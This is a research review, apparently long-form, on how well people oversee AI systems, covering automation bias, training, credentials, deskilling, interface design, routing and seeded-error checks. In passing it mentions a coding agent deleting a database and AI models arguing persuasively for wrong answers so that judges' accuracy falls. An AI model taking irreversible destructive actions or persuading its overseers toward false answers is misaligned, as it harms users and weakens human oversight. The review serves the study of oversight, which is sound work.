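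Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from written descriptions and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. The researchers deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations for a randomly chosen half of the doctors. These doctors scored 73.3% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for doctors who had error-free advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (interval 8.3 to 19.7).

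The doctors with faulty advice put the correct diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. The advice contained errors in only half of their cases, so if they did as well as the other doctors on the rest, they got about 62% of the cases with faulty advice right. That would mean they resisted the bad advice, or never saw it, in most of those cases. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

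The trial shows that a 20-hour course does not fully protect doctors from bad advice, but it can't show how much the course helped, because every doctor had taken it. Untrained doctors might have scored 70% or 50% with the same faulty advice. The trial also had no group working without AI, so some of the gap may come from good advice helping one group rather than bad advice misleading the other.

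Half of the recommendations in the faulty group were wrong, a far higher share than most overseers would see. People tend to become less suspicious as errors become rarer, so the same doctors might do worse with a system that was wrong once in fifty cases.

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a randomised trial with 60 doctors, has the same limitation because all its participants had training in AI. Both trials provide some evidence of what trained doctors do with a language model, but a hospital deciding whether to pay for a course needs to know what those doctors would have done without the training.

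Other research on literacy courses measures knowledge. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who played the part of a language model being trained scored 55.2 on an AI literacy scale, compared with 51.4 in the control group, but they did not score significantly higher on its items about recognising AI persuasion. A literacy score is also only a surrogate measure, like the DeKalb students' road-test results.

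AI literacy may not be enough to catch errors, because language models make mistakes that sound right. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* argues that even doctors who have learned to recognise AI errors may miss plausible ones. It cites an experiment in which researchers put one false detail into each of 300 case descriptions. Six language models accepted or elaborated on the false detail in 66% of their responses on average. The models therefore needed checking, but the experiment did not measure how often trained doctors would notice such errors.

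### Teaching people how to check

A more practical course would teach techniques for testing an AI system's answers. In a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, people working with a chatbot answered difficult questions better than people or the chatbot alone. The participants said it helped to ask for specific facts first, cross-examine the chatbot about each possible answer, and make it explain its reasoning.

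Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, taught these techniques to 192 people in a tutorial that took a median of 18 minutes. Each participant then answered four questions by talking to GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chatbot model. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, and each had two possible answers. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's own answer was wrong for exactly one.

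After their conversations, participants were right 71% of the time. They would have scored 75% by accepting every answer the model gave when asked directly. They got the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model was wrong, a detection rate of about 38%. Their overall score implies that they also missed the right answer in about 18% of the cases where the model was correct.

Some of this detection was luck. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model switched to the correct answer during the conversation and gave arguments for it, so participants only had to accept it. In another 40, they noticed contradictions in the model's responses, worked out the answer from information in those responses, or did both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would fail against a model that was wrong but consistent.

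Everyone took the tutorial, so the study can't measure what the tutorial added. It does show that a short lesson in cross-examination did not make laypeople reliable at checking specialist answers. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the 2022 data and found that, on factual questions, people who sent the chatbot more than one message were less likely to answer correctly. People may only have asked more when they were struggling. But the finding fits a simple explanation for the earlier success, that people answered the questions they knew and trusted the chatbot on the rest.

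The researchers did randomise one part of the study, but it was closer to an interface change than to training. Half the participants first read AI-written arguments for both answers. They did better than the other half when the model was wrong, but this was an exploratory analysis, and their overall accuracy did not improve significantly more.

#### Confidence in wrong answers

In a second study, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 similar questions each over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers saw an answer from GPT-4, a stronger model, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, and the freelancers knew that the answers were usually but not always correct. Half of the freelancers also received an AI-written list of points to check, much like one a course might hand out.

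The list did not help. People who had it were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without it. Experts judged that only about 40% of the suggested checks would lead a layperson in a useful direction, so a better list might have helped. Ten other people who researched the questions without seeing any AI answer also scored 73%, though ten is too few for a precise comparison.

Doing research made people more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. The same was true of the freelancers who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became surer of the conclusion whenever they found support for any of the claims behind it. If an AI answer contains five true statements and a false conclusion, someone who confirms the five statements may become more confident in the false conclusion. Telling overseers to check sources could therefore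 backfire unless they also learn to look for evidence against the answer.

### Practice with feedback

People who practise with feedback judge a series of outputs, learn which ones were wrong, and try again. McCarley and colleagues' volunteers got better at finding knives in X-ray images after practising this way, but the study had no untrained group for comparison.

The recent experiments on AI advice did not test this kind of practice. Vicente and Matute gave all their participants feedback in the practice round, but on classifying cells, not on catching an AI system's mistakes. In the spacecraft experiment by Bahner and colleagues, students who experienced failures also received feedback, so the effects of the two cannot be separated. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot exercise in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on AI and then worked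 with a chatbot. It notes that there has been little evaluation of automation bias at this stage of medical training.

Caruso and colleagues found that feedback can make people more reluctant to report rare targets. A practice set for overseers would therefore probably need to contain far more errors than their real work does.

### Better judgement or more suspicion

Only some of these experiments report false alarms, so it is not always clear whether training improved people's judgement or just made them more suspicious.

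| Training | Errors caught without it | Errors caught with it | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation of automation bias (cockpit) | 36% of wrong instructions | 57% | Unknown |
| Experience of missed alarms (spacecraft) | 20% at the first miss | 82% | Unknown |
| Experience of a wrong diagnosis (spacecraft) | 80% | 95% | Unknown |
| Warning that 20% of advice is wrong (tissue samples) | 71% | 87% | 1.0% without, 1.6% with |
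| General warning, second experiment (tissue samples) | 70% | 83% | 1.2% without, 1.5% with |
| General warning, third experiment (tissue samples) | 65% | 68% | 0.8% without, 1.2% with |
| Practice with feedback (X-ray images) | 71% before | 80% after | About 4% to 5% throughout |

The warnings seem to have made people better at telling correct outputs from wrong ones. If the first warning had the same effect on someone checking 1,000 outputs, 20 of them wrong, that person would catch about 17 of the errors instead of 14, and would wrongly stop about 16 correct outputs instead of 10. Most employers would accept that trade-off, and the increase in false alarms is small enough to be due to chance.

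This is probably because the tissue samples were easy to judge. People working alone got 96% of the critical samples right, so a warning only had to make them look at the sample before they accepted the label. In the study with the invented language and the legal questions, people's own first guesses were right only 55% of the time, and looking harder gave them little basis for a better judgment.

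The checklist in Recchia and colleagues' second study may even have made people worse at telling the AI's correct answers from its wrong ones. People who had the checklist gained less confidence in the correct answers than people without it, but became just as confident in the wrong ones. Similarly, in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), changes to the interface affected how often people followed the AI but not how well they separated its good advice from its bad.

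A warning is therefore most likely to help an overseer who could recognise an error but isn't looking for one. The testers in Anthropic's study may have been like this, since the planted commands were clearly dangerous to anyone who read them. A warning would be less help to someone reviewing a summary of unfamiliar case law, who needs to know the law or have a way to learn it.

### Whether the gains last

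None of these experiments shows that the benefits of training last for weeks or months. The second warning experiment took participants about 14 minutes, and the longest sessions in the spacecraft experiments continued for two hours after the first failure. An employer would want the training behind a certificate to help for much longer than that.

The benefit of seeing an aid fail may fade even within two hours. In Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment, some students saw the aid fail early on. None of the 22 who then saw five correct diagnoses accepted the next wrong one, but two of the 22 who saw twenty did. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the students' trust in the aid also recovered gradually as it kept working.

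People can keep making a faulty AI system's errors after they stop using it. After Vicente and Matute switched off the AI in their third experiment, people who had used it without a warning still misclassified 24% of the samples it used to get wrong, compared with 15% for people who had been warned and 6% for people who had never used it. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning reduced this effect, but the difference between 15% and 24% was not statistically significant. Overseers who practise without the AI to maintain their skills could therefore still repeat its mistakes.

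None of these studies trained people on one AI model and tested them on another. The spacecraft simulations are discouraging, since what people learned about one function of an aid did not carry over to another function of the same aid. Practice at finding knives also transferred only partly to knives of a different shape. The language models in these experiments were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now well behind the best systems, so overseers today probably face mistakes that are rarer and harder to spot.

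### Certified and uncertified overseers

None of these studies compares certified with uncertified overseers on real outcomes, such as missed bleeds or dangerous commands that ran. Such a comparison may exist in some field, but for now the case for certifying AI overseers rests on indirect evidence.

It is hard to compare certified overseers with uncertified ones, partly because one of the two groups is often missing. European airports certify all their screeners, so they have no uncertified group. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests that hospitals do not routinely assess AI literacy before they introduce a system. Where certificates are voluntary, differences between the people who choose to get certified and those who don't would also distort the comparison.

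The experiments on training can't fill this gap, because a certificate may not reflect the kind of training that worked. Someone could earn one by attending lectures on AI literacy without seeing the system fail. The results also come mostly from students and online volunteers working on simulated tasks, and none of the experiments measured harm to a real patient or customer.

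## Do qualified professionals oversee AI better than other people?

Qualified professionals usually resist wrong AI advice better than beginners in the same field, but they still accept a lot of it. Studies of these professionals are the closest evidence on what a certificate might signal, because there is no direct comparison of certified and uncertified AI overseers. These studies suggest that knowing the subject helps, but advanced degrees and confidence with technology may not.

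### Teachers checking a wrong grade

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 working teachers in Greece to review a grade that was plainly wrong. The teachers averaged about 20 years of experience. Each saw one student exercise in their own subject, a list marking the five answers as correct or incorrect, and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. They then entered the grade they thought the exercise deserved.

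The researchers randomised whether teachers read that a colleague or an AI system had suggested the grade, which was always a 5. They also randomised whether the student had given four correct answers, which made the fair grade 8 and the suggestion too harsh, or one correct answer, which made the fair grade 2 and the suggestion too lenient. They measured how far the teacher's grade was from the fair one, so a teacher who kept the 5 was 3 points off.

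| Suggested grade of 5 | Average distance, colleague's grade | Average distance, AI's grade | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair grade 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient (fair grade 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

Goulas and colleagues emphasise that harsh grades stayed 22% further from the fair grade when they had the AI label. That figure is adjusted for teachers' subjects, counties and other characteristics. The raw averages differ by only 0.20 points, or 14%.

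The teachers' poor checking under both labels seems more important than the gap between the labels. We can't tell from these averages how many teachers missed the error. A distance of 1.5 could mean that half of them left the grade unchanged and half corrected it fully, or that they all corrected it halfway. Either way, about half of a harsh error remained, even though teachers could work out the fair grade by counting the correct answers. Even more of a lenient error remained, perhaps because teachers were reluctant to give a student 2 out of 10. Some teachers may have disagreed about what each answer was worth, but the main result held when the researchers moved the fair grade by a point.

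Goulas and colleagues asked teachers afterwards how they saw whoever had suggested the grade, to help explain the effect of the AI label. Perceived ability statistically accounted for about 73% of the effect on harsh grades, and perceived responsibility for about 47%. These shares can add up to more than 100% because the researchers analysed each perception separately. They infer that strictness makes an AI system look competent, so teachers leave its harsh grades unchanged.

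This explanation is doubtful. Teachers gave these ratings after grading, so they may have been justifying what they had just done. They also rated the AI as less able than the human colleague in both scenarios, though the difference was smaller when the grade was harsh. It is hard to see why they would defer more to the grader they considered less able.

The AI label had its clearest effect on harsh grades among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. It added about 0.4 to 0.5 points in each group. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes the younger, more educated and more tech-confident teachers as the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. That goes further than the results, because the estimates compare how each group treated AI grades and human grades, so a group could show a large effect because it was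 unusually good at correcting colleagues. The differences between groups are also uncertain. Still, the results don't suggest that a postgraduate degree or confidence with technology protects people from an AI system's mistakes.

The experiment included only teachers, so it can't show whether they check grades better than other people. It does show that a qualification and two decades of practice don't guarantee that someone will correct an obvious error.

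### Radiologists with different levels of experience

Experience made a large difference in an earlier experiment. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

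| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the AI was right | Rated correctly when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists correctly rated five or six of the 12 mammograms with wrong AI suggestions, compared with two or three for the inexperienced radiologists. All three groups did about equally well when the suggestions were right. A hospital that assessed its radiologists only on cases the AI got right would miss the difference between them.

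*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, warns against applying these percentages directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated. The figures also compare cases where the AI's suggestion was right with cases where it was wrong, rather than readings with and without AI, so they don't show how many of the mistakes the suggestions caused.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, on 20 brain scans. They read each scan twice, once with a commercial AI product and once without, at least four weeks apart. The software had marked at least one aneurysm that was not there on half of the scans.

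The three groups of readers also had different credentials. Three were residents (doctors still in training), three were board-certified radiologists, and three were board-certified neuroradiologists, who specialise in the brain. When residents read the places that the software had wrongly marked, they were certain 63% of the time without AI that there was no aneurysm, but only 23% of the time with AI. The figure fell from 60% to 47% among the certified radiologists, a change that could be due to chance, and stayed at 63% among the neuroradiologists.

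The software also raised the share of real aneurysms that the residents found from 69% to 100%, while both certified groups found at least 94% with or without it. A supervisor who counted only detected aneurysms would have concluded that the software had closed the gap between residents and specialists, and would have missed how often it misled the residents about healthy vessels.

With three readers in each group, one unusually careful neuroradiologist could have changed the result. But the result is consistent with *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), which reports that wrong AI feedback reduced accuracy by 9.6% among radiography students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers.

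Kim and colleagues mainly tested commission errors, and omission errors may be harder for professionals to avoid. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which radiologists' median detection rate for cancer fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested there was none. The radiologists also looked at these cases less closely.

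Professionals can also trust AI too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own judgement. But the same shadow on an X-ray can mislead both the radiologist and the AI, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent tests.

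An overseer who distrusts every output will look skilled in an experiment full of wrong advice but perform badly with a system that is usually right. The very experienced radiologists in the mammogram study probably weren't just more suspicious, since they did at least as well as the others when the AI was right.

### Three kinds of knowledge

Overseers can draw on knowledge of the subject, of the AI system's failures and of the oversight procedure. Subject knowledge lets a radiologist recognise a bleed on a head scan. Knowing the system's failures includes knowing which bleeds it tends to miss. Knowing the procedure includes knowing when to look at the scan without the AI's marks, when to ask for a second opinion and how to override the result.

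Subject knowledge has the best evidence behind it, partly because researchers can easily sort doctors by experience. But people don't always use what they know. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), residents classified breast images and recommended what to do next for the patient, sometimes with a wrong AI estimate of the risk. In 19.4% of the cases they classified correctly, they still changed their recommendation to follow the AI. They made the right recommendation after a wrong classification in only 4.3% of evaluations.

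Some professionals may defer to AI for reasons that have little to do with knowledge. Two of the radiologists who worked with Kim and colleagues said they would feel obliged to follow up the software's findings, even those they doubted, because of possible legal consequences.

#### Medical training without knowledge of the disease

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether medical training helps doctors notice an AI system's mistakes when they know nothing about the disease. Each of 105 doctors decided whether to give an invented drug to 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive, but the drug worked equally well in both groups. In each group, 70% of treated patients recovered, compared with 20% of untreated patients. The doctors saw the outcome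 after each decision.

The doctors treated 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct answer was 50 for both groups, but their average ratings were 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second. They may have been counting recoveries instead of comparing rates. A typical doctor would have seen about 19 treated patients recover in the first group and 12 in the second, because they had treated more people in the first.

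In a second experiment, with 118 other doctors, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The correct effectiveness rating was zero, but the doctors rated the drug at 67.6 for patients labelled highly sensitive and 47.2 for the rest.

An earlier experiment found the same pattern among ordinary internet users, so medical training doesn't seem to have prevented the mistake. But the two studies tested doctors and laypeople separately, and doctors who know nothing about a disease have some reason to trust a classification they assume someone has validated. Vinas and colleagues accept that this could be sensible deference. Deference explains the doctors' treatment decisions better than their beliefs about the drug, which they could have corrected using evidence from 60 patients.

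#### General and specific knowledge of AI failures

Knowing how an AI system fails seems to be more useful to overseers than general scepticism, but only for catching that kind of failure. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review, describes research on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong AI advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable. By contrast, the students in the spacecraft experiments who had seen an aid miss alarms became much better at catching missed alarms, though not wrong diagnoses.

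However, a blog post by the software company Evolution AI describes a radiology study in which years of experience, specialist training and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict who would be harmed by AI assistance. This is a second-hand account from a vendor, so it deserves less weight than the experiments above. Still, the benefit of experience may vary between tasks more than the mammogram study suggests.

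None of the experiments above measured all three kinds of knowledge in the same people, so nobody knows how much each adds. They probably depend on each other. For example, specialists cannot use their knowledge of scans if they never open the original, and opening it does little for a diligent checker who cannot read scans.

### Experienced users of coding agents

The best recent data on how people's oversight of AI changes with experience come from Claude Code. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic reports that users with about 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted it in about 9%. According to Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, which summarises the same research, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without asking for approval about 20% of the time, and this rose to over 40% by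 750 sessions.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve actions one at a time, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when they see a problem. This could be better oversight even though it involves fewer approvals. Someone who skips the prompts but watches what the agent is doing could catch more problems than someone who approves 100 prompts without reading them, as some testers in Anthropic's later study may have done.

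People also seem to pay more attention when they have a real choice to make. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans but only 3% of its permission requests. Many of the plan rejections probably reflect preferences about the work rather than safety concerns, but they show that users who approve nearly every command are willing to say no.

Stepping in later can fail because some actions can't be undone. A programmer who notices a badly designed function can ask the agent to rewrite it, but if the agent has deleted a database, it may be too late to fix. Requiring fewer approvals is therefore easier to justify when mistakes are reversible.

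The interruption figures also don't show that experienced users catch more errors. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, these users give the agent more freedom but don't intervene much more often. If their turns contained twice as many actions as beginners' turns, interrupting 9% of them would mean slightly fewer interruptions per action. Users may also interrupt because they have changed their minds, not because the agent has made a mistake. People who reach 750 sessions differ from those who give up after ten, so the change may not come entirely from experience. To judge whether experienced users' approach is safer, researchers would need to count the dangerous actions that new and experienced users stopped and missed on similar tasks.

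### Loss of skill after AI assistance

Professionals may lose skill after they earn their credential, and AI assistance may speed up the decline. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious areas on the screen. The doctor has to judge those marks and find any growths the software misses, which requires the same skill as working without it.

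Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy. They looked only at colonoscopies performed without AI, and compared the three months before its introduction with the three months after (Zhou 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each doctor had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the fall.

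Differences between the patients might explain some of the change. The study was observational, and the later group included fewer women and more people who had sedation. The researchers adjusted for measured differences, but Zhou notes that others may remain. The researchers also did not report how long the doctors spent examining the bowel, which affects how much they find. Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

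A later Norwegian trial found no clear loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and counted those in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
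|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had the software, and neither group changed significantly between the first and last phases. But the trial doesn't rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The inexperienced doctors had gained more than a year of practice by the last phase, which could have hidden some loss. All the doctors went through the phases in the same order, so the researchers could not separate the effect of AI from other changes over time.

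Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when their unaided performance fell, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. If so, it may reflect how carefully doctors look more than what they can recognise. Even a temporary loss would be a problem for oversight, because an overseer normally works with the AI running.

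AI might help beginners learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) linked early training with AI to better colonoscopies later, but their study was retrospective and included only six doctors. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' detection rates without AI did not decline after they started using the software, though ordinary learning during that time could have hidden a loss of skill.

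Even if doctors lose some of their unaided skill, patients may be no worse off overall while the software works. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7% without it. The loss would matter most when the software fails or is unavailable, and a credential earned before the doctor started using AI would not reflect that loss.

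### What professionals have besides credentials

Professionals differ from other people in more than their credentials. In the aneurysm study, the neuroradiologists had worked in radiology for 8 to 18 years and the residents for a year or less. The neuroradiologists' resistance to false alarms could come from their certification, their training, the thousands of scans they had read or the ability that got them into the specialty. Qualified people may also trust technology less because they are older, as the radiography study suggests.

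These studies therefore can't show whether a certificate would improve oversight without the years of practice that usually come with a medical one. If practice is what protects the neuroradiologists, a two-day course in AI oversight would not give a resident the same protection. To isolate the effect of a certificate, researchers would have to compare how well certified and uncertified people with similar ability and experience check the same AI outputs.

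## How much do the design of the system and of the job change oversight?

Design can change how often overseers accept an AI system's outputs, but changes that make people accept fewer wrong outputs often make them accept fewer correct ones too. The measures with better evidence reduce the number of cases overseers have to check or give them information that doesn't come from the AI. The few experiments that have compared design with training don't show that either is generally better.

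### What the interface shows

An interface can require overseers to give their own judgement before they see the AI's. They then have to look at the case themselves, and they can see when their answer differs from the AI's. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this with 199 people who chose healthier ingredients for meals with advice from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before they saw the advice, while others had to wait for it or click to request it. Taken together, these designs led people to follow wrong advice less often than when they saw the advice immediately with an explanation. People still followed some wrong advice, and they liked the most effective designs least. The designs helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't.

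The results were less encouraging for professionals in *Who Goes First?* (2022), by Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, in which 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. This looks more like greater suspicion of the AI than better judgement. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion, perhaps because they had already committed themselves to an answer.

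Asking overseers for their own answer before they see the AI's could take more time, although it didn't for the radiologists. It would slow a programmer down much more, because the programmer would have to work out each command, which is the work the coding agent was meant to do.

#### Showing uncertainty

An interface can also show how sure the system is, so that people look harder at doubtful outputs. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Sunnie Kim, Vera Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people medical questions, some with answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less and got more questions right. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*,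 Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that confidence scores helped people trust a model at the right times but did not make their final decisions more accurate.

These displays help only if the system tends to show low confidence when it is wrong. Suppose a system makes 20 errors and shows low confidence on 12 of them. An overseer who concentrates on the low-confidence outputs may catch more of those 12, but the other 8 look safer than they would without the display.

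#### Explanations

Explanations can make an AI's wrong answers more convincing, even though they are meant to help people check its reasoning. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether or not it was correct, as in the antidepressant experiment described earlier.

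An explanation can reduce this problem if it makes the answer easy to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, ran five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation made checking the answer much easier than solving the maze. Anyone can see whether a route drawn through a maze crosses a wall, but checking a paragraph that defends a medical diagnosis usually takes medical knowledge.

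Persuasive systems make the problem worse. Recchia and colleagues describe research by Khan and colleagues in which an AI argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. Judges agreed with stronger AI models more often, so the judges' accuracy fell as the models improved. Showing judges arguments for both answers, as Recchia and colleagues did in their own experiment, seems to solve only part of the problem.

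The same paper summarises a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. They tended to outperform both when the people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI when it was better. Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence reliably changed the result. Studies from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, showed no average loss, so the finding may not apply to newer systems. Average accuracy is also an incomplete measure of oversight, since preventing one disaster may justify several unnecessary interruptions.

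### Which outputs reach a person

A system can send people only the doubtful cases. The best evidence for this comes from a Swedish breast-screening trial, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023). Sweden normally has two radiologists read each mammogram. In the trial, software scored each woman's mammograms for risk from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest.

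Among about 80,000 women, screening under the new arrangement found 6.1 cancers per 1,000, compared with 5.1 under standard reading. The false alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings under the new arrangement. They also saw the software's scores and marks, so the trial can't show how much of the benefit came from routing. At least one person still read every woman's scans, and it would be riskier to have no one review the cases that software rates as safe.

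Whether routing catches more errors depends on how the overseer behaves. Suppose the hypothetical overseer from earlier receives only the 200 most doubtful of 1,000 outputs, and these include 16 of the 20 errors.

| | Checks all 1,000 | Checks the 200 most doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Share of checked outputs that are wrong | 2% | 8% |
| **If the overseer always catches 60% of errors and rejects 5% of correct outputs** | | |
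| Errors caught | 12 | About 10 |
| Correct outputs stopped | 49 | 9 |
| **If the overseer tries to make as few mistakes as possible in total** | | |
| Errors caught | About 3 | About 6 |
| Correct outputs stopped | About 1 | About 2 |

Routing makes an overseer who was checking everything carefully miss a couple more errors, but it cuts their work by four-fifths and prevents most of their false alarms. If the overseer had nearly stopped expecting errors, routing doubles the number they catch, because errors are more common in the outputs they review. Neither overseer can catch the four errors that the system was sure about, so an employer would also need to check a random sample of the outputs that skip review.

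Based on their radiology experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues suggest that, unless radiologists can learn to use AI predictions better, most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and seldom to a radiologist with AI assistance.

#### Time and volume

Experts miss more when they rush. In *The Effect of Faster Reporting Speed for Imaging Studies on the Number of Misses and Interpretation Errors* (2015), Sokolovskaya, Shinde and colleagues asked five radiologists to read abdominal CT scans at their normal pace and then at about twice that pace. The radiologists made major mistakes on 10% of scans at the normal pace and 27% at the faster one. This was a small pilot study without AI, but a radiologist checking an AI system's reading also needs time to look at the scan. Recchia and colleagues also cite a review which found that automation bias gets worse when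 people have more to think about.

Limiting how many outputs each overseer reviews is simple but expensive. An overseer who spends 15 seconds on each output needs about 4 hours for 1,000 outputs, while one who spends a minute on each needs about 17 hours. To allow for the extra time, the employer has to hire more people, use the system less or send fewer outputs for review. An employer that sets a minimum time per case without doing any of these will probably get a backlog.

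### Oversight as a job

Even with enough time, people may not want to check a machine's work. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked people with expertise in psychology or computer science to oversee an AI system that graded student tests. Four groups each attended two sessions of two hours. In the first, participants had 20 minutes to check the points the AI had given to 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. In the second, they designed a better interface on paper.

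Many participants started by checking every answer, and found this frustrating and ineffective. They felt better about approaches that let them use judgement, such as looking for the AI's typical mistakes or making sure borderline cases were graded fairly. Some preferred to focus on tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade. That may keep an overseer motivated, but the AI's worst mistakes could be in the other tests.

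Participants wanted to understand their responsibilities, see how the AI reached its decisions, contribute something meaningful, and discuss cases with colleagues and with the AI. Faas and colleagues combined these wishes with the SMART model from organisational psychology to produce 12 considerations for designing oversight interfaces. In the SMART model, good work is stimulating, gives people mastery and autonomy, connects them with others and makes tolerable demands.

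These ideas address a weakness in most of the interface experiments, which last minutes or hours and can't show what happens when someone does the job for a year. But the study did not test whether its designs help people catch more errors. Some of the participants' requests could also reduce accuracy. Seeing the AI's reasoning can make wrong answers more persuasive, and discussing a case with a colleague before judging it makes the two judgements less independent.

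### Checking the checkers

Employers usually can't tell from ordinary work whether an overseer is paying attention, because approving a correct output looks the same whether or not the overseer read it. An employer can check by deliberately adding errors to some outputs, and can tell the overseer afterwards which ones they missed.

Seeded errors might also improve performance by making errors less rare. Adding 20 of them to 1,000 outputs containing 20 real errors raises the share that are wrong from 2% to about 4%. If the hypothetical overseer adjusted to this while trying to make as few mistakes as possible, they would catch about 23% of the real errors instead of 14%. Evidence from airport screening provides some support for this effect, though false alarms may also increase.

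The mix of planted items matters too. Le, Edmonds and colleagues (2010), in *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation*, gave online workers practice questions with known answers and feedback while they rated search results. Workers were most accurate when each possible answer was equally common among the practice questions. When one answer dominated, they came to favour it. An AI company that plants only one kind of error could teach its overseers to report that kind too often.

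Planted errors take time, and somebody has to make sure they never take effect. For example, if a programmer approves a planted command to delete a database, the command has to be harmless.

#### The contractors who grade OpenAI's outputs

Human graders are a check on AI because companies use their ratings to improve models. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) reported in September that contractors hired to rate OpenAI's outputs had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. Cox relied on internal documents and interviews with anonymous contractors, one of whom shared what appeared to be a termination letter. Another, who had trained models for several companies, admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one.

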